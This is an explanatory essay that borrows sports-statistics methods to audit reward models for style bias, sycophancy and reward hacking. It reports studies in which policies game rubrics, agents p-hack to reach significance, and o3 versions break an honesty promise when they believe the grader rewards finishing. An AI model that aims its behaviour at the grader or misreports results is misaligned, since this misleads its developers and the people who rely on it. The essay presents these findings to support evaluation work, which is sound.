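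O'Connor's review couldn't show whether scorekeepers elsewhere had missed some of Jackson's blocks, which would also widen the gap. With hundreds of players in the league, a few will have lopsided records over half a season by luck. O'Connor's check of every play behind the home average is a better model for an audit than the accuser's approach, which started from a striking average and looked for plays to support it. If long answers earn high rewards, for example, the evaluator should check whether those answers are better before concluding that the reward model is biased toward length.

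### Why generosity matters less than bias

The split between generosity and bias carries over well to reward models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score for a response a to a prompt x as

r(x, a) = q(x, a) + b(x) + e(x, a)

where q is the true quality, b is an offset that applies to every response to that prompt, and e is an error that depends on the response. The offset b corresponds to generosity. A systematic pattern in e, such as extra reward for confident answers, corresponds to bias.

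A reward model's bias can reverse the ranking of two answers to a question, while adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Suppose the answers have true qualities of 1.0 and 1.3, and the reward model adds 0.5 for praising the user. If only the weaker answer praises the user, it will score 1.5 and rank first, and a policy can learn to add such praise.

Generosity matters when an evaluator compares average rewards on different sets of prompts, just as it matters when an analyst compares assists from Utah and Atlanta. The developer in the invented example used the same questions and the same reward model before and after training, so the offsets cancel out. The 1.2 gain must therefore come from better answers or from errors that favour the new ones.

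### Pairs that separate style from quality

The simplest test for bias is to give the reward model two responses of equal quality that differ in one stylistic feature. An unbiased model should score them similarly. A stricter test adds the feature to the worse of two responses, to check whether the reward model scores the worse one higher because of its style.

RM-Bench, a benchmark described in *Patterning in Practice* (2026), systematically tests reward models for style bias. It has a correct and an incorrect response to each prompt, each written in three styles: short and plain, longer, and longer with formatting. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine pairs. In the easy pairs the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the normal pairs the styles match, and in the hard pairs the incorrect response is more elaborate. A reward model that relies on length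 or formatting will do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones, a difference that a single average over all nine would conceal.

Newer tests cover more features. *BiasReducer* (2026) combines the hard pairs from RM-Bench with JudgeBiasBench, a 2026 benchmark that tests separately for length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. The paper also uses Arena-StyleConflict, a set of pairs in which style conflicts with human preference.

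*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent results, from tests of five reward models. The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer (184) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477). Padding a correct answer shouldn't change how often it beats the incorrect one. An older reward model, based on the language model DeBERTa, favoured the wordy answers, as expected. Several newer ones were biased against wordy answers and sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

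An evaluator can't assume that longer answers score higher. Removing one bias may also strengthen the incentive to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length is most likely to shift that incentive towards sycophancy and expressed confidence, so the evaluator should repeat all the tests after any fix.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models have a strong bias toward answers that sound certain. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models scored wrong answers higher when stated directly than when hedged. Training a policy on such scores rewards it for sounding certain whether or not it is right.

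To test for sycophancy, the researchers kept only questions on which a reward model had ranked the correct answer first. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and recorded how often the reward model ranked that suggestion first.

| Reward model | Sided with a wrong suggestion | Sided with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
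| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

A scorer that ignored the suggestions would have scored 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. The AllenAI model nearly reached 100% in the second column, but it also often preferred the wrong answers that users suggested. Even correct suggestions caused DeBERTa to demote many answers that it had previously ranked first, so its results suggest general instability as well as sycophancy.

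These tests mostly use questions with checkable answers. Scorekeepers were more biased when they had more room for judgement, and reward models may likewise be more biased on open-ended questions, where it is much harder to show that two answers are equally good.

### What a high benchmark score leaves out

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a general benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. In the first five, the reward model must pick the one acceptable response out of four, so guessing would score 25%. About 70% of the prompts came from people's conversations with chatbots and hadn't appeared in earlier tests.

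The ties section comes closest to a direct test of bias. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow and has seven correct answers. A good reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. If "red" scored far above "green", a policy would learn to say "red" even though both are equally correct.

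The best reward model in the original results, Skywork-Llama-8B, averaged 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions and 81.2% on ties. The same model sided with a wrong user on 30.8% of the questions it could otherwise answer. The benchmark doesn't test for this, so the model's top score is not evidence against sycophancy.

Malik and colleagues also checked whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models work in use. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses to prompts from other tests. The correlation between benchmark scores and the quality of those choices was 0.87. The relationship was much weaker when they used 17 reward models to train a policy. Reward models built from a model closely related to the policy produced similar results, though their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Some high-scoring reward models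 built from a different starting model did much worse. An evaluator should therefore test the reward model on responses from the policy it will actually train.

### Changing the wording but not the ranking

A reward model can also fail because small changes in wording alter its scores. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applied 28 changes to the original RewardBench, after which the better response should still rank first. Some were mechanical, such as putting quotation marks around the text, and others imitated ordinary noise, such as typing errors, paraphrases, or translation into Spanish and back. Most of the changes applied equally to both responses, so any loss of style should have affected both equally.

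All ten of the leading reward models they tested lost accuracy, and some did worse than random guessing on certain changes. The mathematics problems showed why most clearly. In the original benchmark, every correct solution put its final answer in a box, and every incorrect one put it under an "Answer" heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from more than 95% to as low as 73%, which showed that the models had been relying partly on the format to identify correct solutions.

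The reward models' rankings also changed. Among the seven that assign a numerical score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A developer who picked the top model on the original benchmark might have picked a different one after correcting for small differences in presentation.

A policy that tries many wordings can find those that happen to score well, even when such instability isn't a bias towards a nameable feature. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. On difficult conversations, the average accuracy lost when the text was altered fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. Accuracy on the unchanged text also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%, but accuracy on the altered text rose from 54.1% to 57.7%. The altered text is probably the better guide to performance outside the benchmark.

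A paraphrase written by a language model may change the meaning or improve the prose, so an evaluator should have people check a sample of the paraphrases before treating a changed ranking as an error.

### Why agreement between reward models proves little

A second scorer can provide a further check. Since the 2017–18 season, the NBA has had an auditor at its replay centre who watches games and recommends corrections. The Ringer reports that the home advantage in assists, which had been 3 to 4% for most of the 2010s, fell to 2% over the next three seasons. The advantage in blocks also almost disappeared, but it was rising again in 2019–20. The auditor is useful partly because the home team doesn't employ them, whereas a second scorekeeper hired by the team might have the same loyalties as the first.

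Reward models often share training data, a starting model or both. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that performed about equally well on familiar data. On unfamiliar data they diverged, but those that started from the same pretrained model diverged less. When one model overrated a response, others that shared its pretrained model tended to overrate it too. Averaging several reward models reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it.

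Afrin and Shihab express the loss of independence as an effective number of scorers. If J reward models have equally variable errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.6, five reward models are worth about 1.5, and a hundred are worth only about 1.7. The shared part of the error also does more damage as a policy searches harder. In best-of-n sampling, their upper limit on how far errors inflate the winning score grows with √(log n), so going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by about 41%.

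Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. If five reward models all add 0.5 for praise, praise might really make answers better by that amount, or all five might be wrong. The scores would be identical in both cases, so the evaluator can't tell which is true from the scores alone and needs a reference outcome from outside the group. Errors in that reference can look like a fault shared by all the reward models, so Afrin and Shihab recommend using two references that work differently, such as an exact answer checker and a separate judge.

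The developer in the invented example can now test the reward model for a bias towards praise. Suppose experts find 200 pairs of answers that are equally good and equally long once the opening sentences are hidden. In each pair, one answer opens with praise and the other doesn't. The reward model scores the answer with praise higher in 150 pairs, or 75%. An unbiased scorer would do so about half the time, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

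A second reward model, trained on the same human judgements, prefers the flattering answer in 72% of the pairs, but this adds little because that model may have learned the same bias. The test is informative because of the experts' judgements. The developer now knows that the policy could have raised its score through praise, but not how much of the 1.2 gain came from praise.

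## Looking for behaviour aimed at the score

A biased reward model gives a policy an easy way to raise its score. An evaluator can check whether training has shaped the policy's behaviour around the score with a test borrowed from economists who study sport. If players try to reach a particular number, too many of their results will fall at or just above it and too few just below, a pattern economists call bunching. The test needs only a list of results, so the evaluator can run it before choosing a measure of quality.

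### Round numbers in basketball

In *Are professional basketball players reference-dependent?*, Lusher, He and Fick (2018) looked for bunching in 718,536 records from the 1986 to 2015 seasons, each covering one player in one game. The twentieth point is worth no more to the team than the nineteenth, and players' bonuses usually depend on other things, such as games played or team wins. A surplus of 20-point games would therefore suggest that players care about reaching 20 for its own sake.

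Low totals are more common than high ones, so comparing the raw counts on either side of 20 isn't enough. Lusher and colleagues used the McCrary density test, which checks for a break in an otherwise smooth distribution. The analyst fits one line to the counts just below a chosen number and another to the counts from that number upwards, then compares their heights where they meet:

t = (height from above − height from below) / standard error

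Suppose, with made-up counts, that players finish on 17, 18 and 19 points in 1,100, 1,050 and 1,000 games. Continuing that trend gives about 950 games at 20 points. If the counts at 20, 21 and 22 are actually 1,080, 1,030 and 980, the distribution jumps by 130 games at 20. A t-ratio above about 2 would mean that chance is unlikely to explain the jump.

The researchers ran the test at each pair of totals between 8 and 47 points. The t-ratios peaked at 10–11, 20–21, 30–31 and 40–41, and all four peaks were statistically significant. Testing every pair guards against false alarms, because baskets are worth two or three points and the distribution is a little uneven everywhere. But the excess was small. Players had 861 more games of 20 or 21 points than a smooth curve for the whole distribution predicted, or about 0.1% of the sample.

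Bunching also requires fairly precise control over the result. McCrary (2008), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, applied the test to two kinds of American vote. Results bunched in roll-call votes in the House of Representatives, where party leaders can count their supporters beforehand, but not in popular elections to the House, where nobody has such precise control.

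The pattern is more striking in rebounds than in points. Among players who recorded at least ten points and ten assists, and so needed ten rebounds for a triple-double, nearly twice as many finished with 10 rebounds as with 11. Home scorekeepers who add the tenth rebound may account for part of this, but they have little discretion in recording points.

Lusher and colleagues also found that the bunching in points came mostly from games with a final margin of 15 or more, and hardly at all from games with a margin under five. Late in the season, it came mostly from players whose teams had lost at least a third of their games and had little chance of a championship. Players seem to chase round numbers when their play no longer affects the team's result, which is also when chasing does the least harm. There are exceptions, such as Golden State's Draymond Green, who finished a game in January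 2016 one assist short of a triple-double and said his team should have lost because he "was chasing a triple-double."

### When a target improves performance

Free throws suggest that behaviour aimed at a personal score can also help the team. They are unopposed shots from a fixed distance, so a player's accuracy depends mostly on skill and concentration. Players with 39 points made 86.2% of their free throws, while players with 40 made 80.9%. Players apparently concentrate harder when the next point would bring them to a round number, and that point counts for the team like any other.

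The size of that gap is unreliable because, judging by the standard errors, it comes from only a few hundred shots on each side. The differences between 29 and 30 points (81.6% and 79.7%) and between 19 and 20 (79.1% and 78.4%) were smaller, and neither was significant at the 5% level. After controlling for the player, the game and the quarter, Lusher and colleagues estimated an average improvement of 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points.

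When a round number was near, players took shots from roughly an inch closer, rather than simply shooting more often. They weren't significantly more likely to make these shots. The data included only passes that led to baskets, so the researchers couldn't check whether a player took a shot when he should have passed. Bunching therefore shows that players pay attention to a number, but an analyst needs other evidence to show that they contributed less in reaching it.

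### Cricketers near a century

Cricket provides a clearer example of harm to the team. A batter scores runs until getting out, and spectators and players celebrate individual scores of 50 and 100. In one-day cricket each side faces a limited number of balls, so a batter who scores slowly uses up balls that the whole team needs.

Gauriot and Page (2015), in *I Take Care of My Own*, studied how batters play near these milestones, using more than 3,500 one-day internationals from 1971 to 2014. Batters approaching 50 or 100 took fewer risks and scored more slowly. Kidd (2015), in *Study reveals inner workings of cricket teams*, reports that their scoring rate after a century was more than 40% higher than in the period leading up to it. The cricket.com.au article *Study proves 'nervous nineties' exist* reports that batters got out twice as often just after a milestone as just before it. Page said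 the hundredth run is just one run for the team but is huge for the batter.

The Cricket Monthly examined 15 years of one-day internationals and found that in 43% of cases, batters in their nineties scored more than 10% slower than they had between 70 and 89. Many batters don't slow down, but 43% is a high share given that batters usually speed up as an innings goes on.

In Test cricket, which lasts up to five days and has no limit on balls, the change goes the other way. *Test cricketers score quickly during the 'nervous nineties'* (Roberts, Little and colleagues, 2023) analysed 712 matches. The average scoring rate rose from 0.59 runs per ball when a batter was on 77 to 0.71 on 99, then dropped to 0.54 on 100. The chance of getting out stayed at about 1.3% per ball throughout. These batters were responding to the milestone, but scoring faster at no greater risk doesn't obviously hurt the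 team. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a change in behaviour at a threshold is harmful, or predict its direction without knowing the task.

Captains also respond to milestones. A Test captain can end the team's own innings early, which cricketers call declaring, to leave more time to get the other side out. In more than 2,000 Tests, Gauriot and Page found that captains were far more likely to declare when a batter had just reached a milestone than when he was just short of it. Although captains are responsible for the result, they were giving up the team's time for one player's statistics.

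Delaying a declaration so that a batter can reach a century may be sensible over a season or a career. Page suggested that the batter, and teammates who appreciate the gesture, may respond with better performances later. Roberts and colleagues add that a century can lift the batting side's spirits and show the bowlers that the batters are in control. Both are plausible, but Gauriot and Page offer the long-run benefit as a conjecture, and the delayed declarations are evidence only of the harm to the team.

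A policy has no morale, so lenient grading won't make it work harder. The free-throw result applies better to policies, because a fixed target in training can also lead to real improvement.

### Pass marks, limits and rubric points

The bunching test needs a fixed threshold where the incentive changes, and an ordinary reward model's score has none. In the invented example, raising the score from 2.1 to 2.2 adds as much reward as raising it from 2.0 to 2.1, so training doesn't favour stopping at any particular score. The group average that some training methods use isn't a fixed threshold either, because it changes from prompt to prompt. The bunching test therefore can't help explain the 1.2 gain.

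Other training set-ups do have fixed thresholds. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) uses a length reward that is full up to one limit and zero past a second, so this reward is a natural candidate for the test. It also rewards code by the share of tests the code passes, which has a maximum but no pass mark.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained reasoning models with a stricter rule, giving zero reward to any response over a set length. The model quickly shortened its responses, then gradually lengthened them again to use more of the allowed length. With the full training method, average length fell by more than 70% and accuracy returned to its earlier level, so users benefited even though the limit had clearly shaped the model's behaviour. An evaluator would need the individual response lengths, not just the average, to test for bunching just under the limit.

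A policy's scores can bunch just above a threshold even if the policy has no knowledge of it. When the reward depends only on reaching a pass mark, a response that barely passes earns as much as a perfect one, and training makes both more likely. So while bunching among players suggests a motive, bunching in a policy's scores may show only that the threshold influenced training.

Rubrics that add up points need a different check. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, trained on medical questions with a weighted checklist. Its checklist score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The model could make up for missing the key decision by adding easy advice, since a reminder to drink water might earn as many points as correctly sending someone to hospital. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever",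 the model produced nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

A histogram of total points could look smooth in such a case. The evaluator should check which criteria the policy has started to meet. If it meets the easy ones more often but the difficult ones no more often than before, the extra points resemble rebounds collected after the game is decided.

The grader can also cause a pile-up. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared AI and human marking of Thai bar-exam essays, and all 15 of Claude Haiku 4.5's cross-graded scores were either 3.5 or 7.5. With a pass mark of 7, every pass would have looked narrow. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that AI judges' scores cluster near the top of a ten-point scale, with frequent ties. The evaluator can check for this by having the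 same grader mark responses from before training, since a pile-up caused by the grader should appear there too.

Finding no significant bunching proves little, particularly in a small sample. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests for manipulation at a threshold, using data from 36 publications. More than 44% of the tests couldn't rule out a jump of 50%. To show that bunching is negligible, an evaluator should decide in advance how large a jump would matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes it.

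There is direct evidence that AI agents select results to pass a threshold when they analyse data. Researchers conventionally call a finding significant if its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme when there is no real effect, is 0.05 or less. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. An analysis chosen in advance would reach significance about 5% of the time, but the agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

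The request invited a search for strong results, so this doesn't show that training taught the agents to chase significance. The experiment does have an advantage over basketball. Without real effects, p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the researchers knew the correct distribution and didn't have to estimate it from neighbouring results.

### A pass mark of 7 out of 10

Suppose the developer in the invented example trains the assistant further with a ten-criterion rubric. A response earns a reward of 1 if it meets at least seven criteria and 0 otherwise. The same grader marks 1,000 responses from before this training and 1,000 from after it.

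| Rubric score | Responses before | Responses after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or less | 220 | 110 |
| 5 | 170 | 90 |
| 6 | 190 | 60 |
| 7 | 180 | 430 |
| 8 | 130 | 180 |
| 9 | 75 | 90 |
| 10 | 35 | 40 |

The pass rate has risen from 42% to 74%. With so few possible scores, fitting lines on either side of 7 makes little sense, but the developer can compare the number of 6s with the number of 7s. Before the training, 49% of the responses that scored 6 or 7 got a 7. Afterwards, 88% did. Both figures have standard errors below 3 percentage points.

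A general improvement wouldn't produce this pattern. If every response had gained a point, 7s would make up about 53% of the 6s and 7s, and far more responses would score 9 or 10. The grader's habits are also an unlikely cause, because the earlier responses show no excess of 7s, though the grader might be more lenient towards the new style.

The training has evidently shaped the responses around the pass mark, but they may still be better than before. To find out, the developer asks experts to check whether new responses that score 7 are as good as old ones with the same score. Suppose 80% of the old responses that scored 7 were factually correct, compared with 70% of those that scored 6. If 80% of the new responses that score 7 are also correct, the policy has probably reached the pass mark by giving better answers, like a player who concentrates on a free throw.

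If only 71% of the new 7s are correct, they resemble the old 6s, and the seventh point probably came from something easy to produce. The drop from 80% to 71% would be about 2.4 standard errors, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The developer can do this check only if the training logs keep the full rubric scores, since a record of only passes and failures wouldn't show the pile-up.

### Behaviour that changes with what is scored

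The cricketers' behaviour also suggests a test that doesn't need scores to pile up at a threshold, so it works with smooth rewards as well as pass marks. A batter on 99 faces much the same bowlers as a batter on 101, and the main difference is the personal reward for reaching 100. An evaluator can similarly keep a model's task fixed and change what the scorer favours, or what the model has learned about the scorer.

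Gunsilius and colleagues used a version of this idea to correct their agents' p-values. After an agent had chosen an analysis, they reset it and reran it on many smaller samples of the same data. They recorded how often it chose the same analysis when a sample made that analysis look at least as favourable as the original result (a₁) and when it didn't (a₀). If the agent first reported a p-value of u, the corrected value is

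u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

An agent that ignores the results chooses the analysis equally often in favourable samples and in the others, so its p-value stays the same. If an agent reports a p-value of 0.04 but chooses the analysis in 60% of the favourable samples and only 25% of the others, the corrected p-value is about 0.09, which is no longer significant.

In one application to real data, GPT-6-Luna chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, despite an explicit attempt to restrain the model's search. In another, Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis throughout. An agent's account of its method is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning it.

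The most direct evidence about graders comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To change those beliefs, they trained two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that favours a behaviour f and developers who favour the opposite. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is

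rate of f when the grader favours it − rate of f when the developers favour it

The two preferences must conflict, because a model that learned only that the grader rewards a coding style might adopt that style after inferring that users want it too. The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party, such as users or the grader, and it identified the right party in a test on short programming tasks.

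They then applied it to intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training. One task forced the model to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to finish the work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% after learning that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. Sensitivity to the grader, the difference between the two rates, rose from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. In a separate experiment, teaching the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average sensitivity from 33 points to 86.

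These results apply to particular coding tasks and to models without safety training, so they don't show how often released chatbots behave this way. The method also requires access to a model's weights for further training. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be easier, but a capable model may recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that sided with the user because they reasoned that a grader would reward that choice.

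Smaller models may fail to apply a stated rule at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a given threshold. With the threshold at 75%, adding a line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then changed the rate by less than one percentage point. An evaluator who changes a scoring rule in the prompt and sees no effect therefore can't rule out that the model's behaviour is aimed at the score.

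Even the stronger test can miss reward model exploitation. Suppose the invented assistant opens 61% of its answers with praise after learning that the grader likes praise and users don't, and 57% after learning the reverse. Its praise hardly depends on its beliefs about the grader, but training may have turned praise into a habit, which would raise the reward whatever the assistant had learned about the grader.

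## Dividing credit by regression

The developer in the invented example still has to find out how much of the 1.2 gain came from praise, because the answers also became longer and slightly more accurate. Basketball analysts use a regression across thousands of lineups to divide a scoring margin among the ten players on the court. The regression estimates each player's effect from how the margin changes as players enter and leave the game.

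### From plus-minus to adjusted plus-minus

Raw plus-minus gives every player on the court full credit for the margin. In 2024–25 Shai Gilgeous-Alexander of the Oklahoma City Thunder, the league's Most Valuable Player, had the highest plus-minus in the NBA at 888. *Lecture 4*, from a university course on sports statistics, shows three of his teammates in the top six. Few people would call Luguentz Dort and Isaiah Joe the second and third best players in the league, but Dort, known mainly for his defence, ranked second with 561, and Joe, who mostly came off the bench, ranked third with 552.

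*Measuring How NBA Players Help Their Teams Win* (Rosenbaum, 2004) introduced adjusted plus-minus (APM) to account for the effects of teammates and opponents. Rosenbaum divided games into stretches without substitutions, more than 60,000 a season. Each stretch is a row in a table, and each player has a column containing 1 if he is on the court for the home team, −1 if he is on the court for the away team and 0 if he isn't playing. The response is the home team's margin per 100 possessions, where a possession is one team's turn with the ball. In an imaginary game in Squared2020's *Deep Dive on Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus I*, the home team wins the first stretch 11–5 over 15 possessions, so the response is 100 × 6/15 = 40.

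The model for stretch i is

y_i = α + (sum of the home players' ratings) − (sum of the away players' ratings) + error

where α is the home advantage. Least squares finds the ratings that make the squared errors as small as possible. Analysts often weight each row by its possessions, because a single basket in a two-possession stretch produces a margin of 100. If X is the table of 1s, −1s and 0s with an extra column of 1s for the home advantage, W holds the weights and y holds the margins, the estimate is

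β̂ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹ XᵀWy

Cauchois (2019), in *Week 5*, a set of lecture notes, writes out the equation for one player, which makes the adjustment easier to see. Ignoring weights and home advantage, it amounts to

player's rating = average margin − average total of his teammates' ratings + average total of his opponents' ratings

Every rating depends on the others, so the regression solves for all of them at once. When a player always has strong teammates, the regression gives the teammates most of the credit for the margins they produce together.

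After this adjustment, Gilgeous-Alexander rates 10.3 points per 100 possessions better in the 2024–25 data than a baseline player, one who played under 250 minutes all season. Joe is 4.1 points better and Dort only 1.9. But Tobias Harris, Mouhamed Gueye and Devin Carter have the highest ratings, all ahead of Nikola Jokić, which is hard to believe. *Lecture 4* weights short and long stretches equally, which probably adds to the noise.

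Rosenbaum's ratings had the same problem. Kevin Garnett ranked first at 19.3 points above average, which was plausible, but nine of the top twenty players were surprising. Six of those nine had standard errors between 4.3 and 6.3 points, so luck could explain much of their apparent value. Rosenbaum called the ratings "quite noisy" and combined them with estimates based on box-score statistics.

### Players who always appear together

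Much of the noise comes from players who share most of their time on court, a problem that statisticians call collinearity. In the extreme case, players A and B always play together and their lineup has a margin of +10. If everyone else is average, least squares looks for ratings a and b that minimize

(10 − a − b)²

Any two ratings that add up to 10 make this zero. They could be 5 and 5, 10 and 0, or 30 and −20, and all of these pairs fit the data equally well.

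Regularized adjusted plus-minus (RAPM) adds a penalty for large ratings, a technique known as ridge regression. With a penalty of λ, the quantity to minimize becomes

(10 − a − b)² + λ(a² + b²)

The minimum is at a = b = 10/(2 + λ), so a penalty of 1 gives each player 3.33. The two ratings add up to only 6.67 because the penalty also pulls the total towards zero. With 100 identical stretches, each player's rating would be 4.98. More data of the same kind brings the total close to 10 but leaves the split equal, even if A did all the work.

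Only a different lineup can improve the split. Suppose A also plays 100 stretches with an average player in B's place, and the margin is still +10. With the same penalty, A's rating rises to 9.9 and B's falls to 0.1.

For a full season, RAPM minimizes the weighted squared errors plus λ times the sum of the squared ratings. Jacobs (2026), in *Possession-Level Player Impact in the Pre-Play-by-Play NBA Era*, gives the solution as

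β̂ = (XᵀWX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀWy

where I is the identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The added term guarantees a single answer. Plain APM can't give one without a baseline group, since raising every player's rating by a point would change nothing when five players on each side cancel out.

The penalty has a second interpretation, as a prior belief about players. It is equivalent to assuming, before seeing any games, that ratings follow a normal distribution around zero with variance τ². If the noise in a single possession has variance σ², then

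λ = σ²/τ²

Noisier data or a stronger belief that players are alike calls for a larger penalty. In the example with A and B, with one stretch and a penalty of 1, the variance of a + b falls by two-thirds from its prior value, but the variance of a − b doesn't change. The equal split therefore comes from the prior and isn't evidence that the players contributed equally.

In *Improved NBA Adjusted +/- Using Regularization and Out-of-Sample Testing*, Sill (2010) brought this method to basketball. He fitted the ratings to games played up to February 2009, then tested them by predicting the winning margins in March and April. He chose λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly fitting the model to most of the earlier games and checking its predictions for the rest. The table gives the typical error in points, measured as the root mean squared error.

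| Prediction method | Fitted to one season | Fitted to three seasons |
|---|---|---|
| APM | 12.76 | 12.01 |
| RAPM | 11.54 | 11.47 |

Predicting the average home advantage for every game gave an error of 12.58, so APM fitted to one season of data predicted games less accurately than ignoring the players altogether. With the penalty, the same data gave useful ratings, and they were very different from the APM ratings. Steve Blake, for example, went from the 22nd percentile to the 73rd.

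Sill's best penalty for one season was 2,000, which corresponds to a prior standard deviation of 3.32 points. If the other players' ratings were already known, a player with 2,000 possessions would keep half of his measured effect and one with 200 would keep about a tenth. A RAPM near zero can therefore mean either that the player is average or that there is little data about him. Jacobs, who reconstructed old games from video, had only 17 games from Kevin Garnett's first season and warns that the prior dominates ratings based on so little data.

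Even the leading players' ranks are uncertain. *Lecture 5*, from the same course as *Lecture 4*, puts Gilgeous-Alexander first in RAPM for 2024–25. But he came first in only 58 of 500 repeats of the calculation, each on a random resample of the season's stretches, and the 95% interval for his rank ran from 1st to about 52nd. Cauchois adds that rankings can change with λ, so an analyst should check whether a conclusion holds for several reasonable values.

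### Lineups that differ from the sum of their players

APM and RAPM assume that a lineup is worth the sum of its players, but two players may do better together than apart, or get in each other's way. *Hypergraph adjusted plus-minus* (Josephs and Upton, 2024) describes a simple extension that adds a column for each pair of players, containing 1 when both are on the court. Five players require 10 extra columns, and a league of 500 has almost 125,000 possible pairs. Josephs and Upton consider the results untenable for combinations of more than two players.

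Rating whole lineups has the opposite problem, because there is too little data on each one. Petridis and Pelechrinis (2026), in *Lineup Regularized Adjusted Plus-Minus (L-RAPM)*, report that an NBA team uses more than 600 lineups in a season, averaging about 25–30 possessions each. With so few possessions, one shot can change a lineup's rating a great deal. A lineup that scores 13 points in 10 possessions is rated at 130 points per 100 possessions, but if it had missed one three-pointer, it would be rated at 100.

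Their remedy is to shrink each lineup's rating towards a prediction based on its players. If π is the league's average points per possession plus the five players' RAPM ratings from the previous season, the penalty for a lineup with rating β is

λ(β − π)²

The less data a lineup has, the closer its estimate stays to π. For lineups with several hundred possessions, the method predicted scoring only slightly better than the raw ratings did. For lineups that hadn't played before, its error was about 5% lower than the error from predicting the league average.

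Grassetti, Lambardi di San Miniato and Mameli (2026), in *Revisiting player contributions in regularized adjusted plus-minus models*, estimated players and lineups together. In their model, a lineup's performance is

(sum of the players' effects) + (lineup effect)

Player and lineup effects both have priors, so a lineup effect departs from zero only if the player effects can't account for the results. The standard deviation of the lineup effects then measures how much combinations of players matter. In the NBA, it fell from about 4 points per 100 possessions in 2002–03 to about 1 in 2022–23. Grassetti and colleagues conclude that a modern NBA lineup is merely a "sum of individuals".

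The estimates don't support a conclusion that strong. The 95% interval for the 2022–23 figure runs from about 0.05 to 3.7 points, so lineup effects could be negligible or nearly as large as in 2002–03. In the 2018–19 Euroleague, Europe's top club competition, the estimate was about 6 points compared with 1.2 in the NBA, but those intervals also overlap widely. Researchers have to test separately, for each league and each reward model, whether a simple sum is good enough.

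### Adjusting chatbot rankings for length and style

AI researchers already use a similar regression to rank chatbots. In an automatic test called AlpacaEval, a chatbot and a baseline model answer the same 805 instructions, and a third language model acts as judge, comparing their answers. The chatbot's score is its win rate, the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The judge favoured long answers, so developers could raise the score by making a chatbot wordier.

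Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, modelled the judge's preference as

P(chatbot preferred) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL/s) + ψγ)

σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and θ is the chatbot's general advantage over the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so each additional word matters less when the difference is already large. The last term accounts for instructions on which the baseline does unusually well or badly. After fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate as if both answers were equally long.

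Depending on whether GPT-4 Turbo was told to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. An older version of GPT-4, which wrote shorter answers, rose 20 places in the ranking. Open-source models trained with RLHF fell the most, which fits the suspicion that their developers had exploited the preference for length. The correlation with a ranking based on human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the p-value for that improvement was 0.07.

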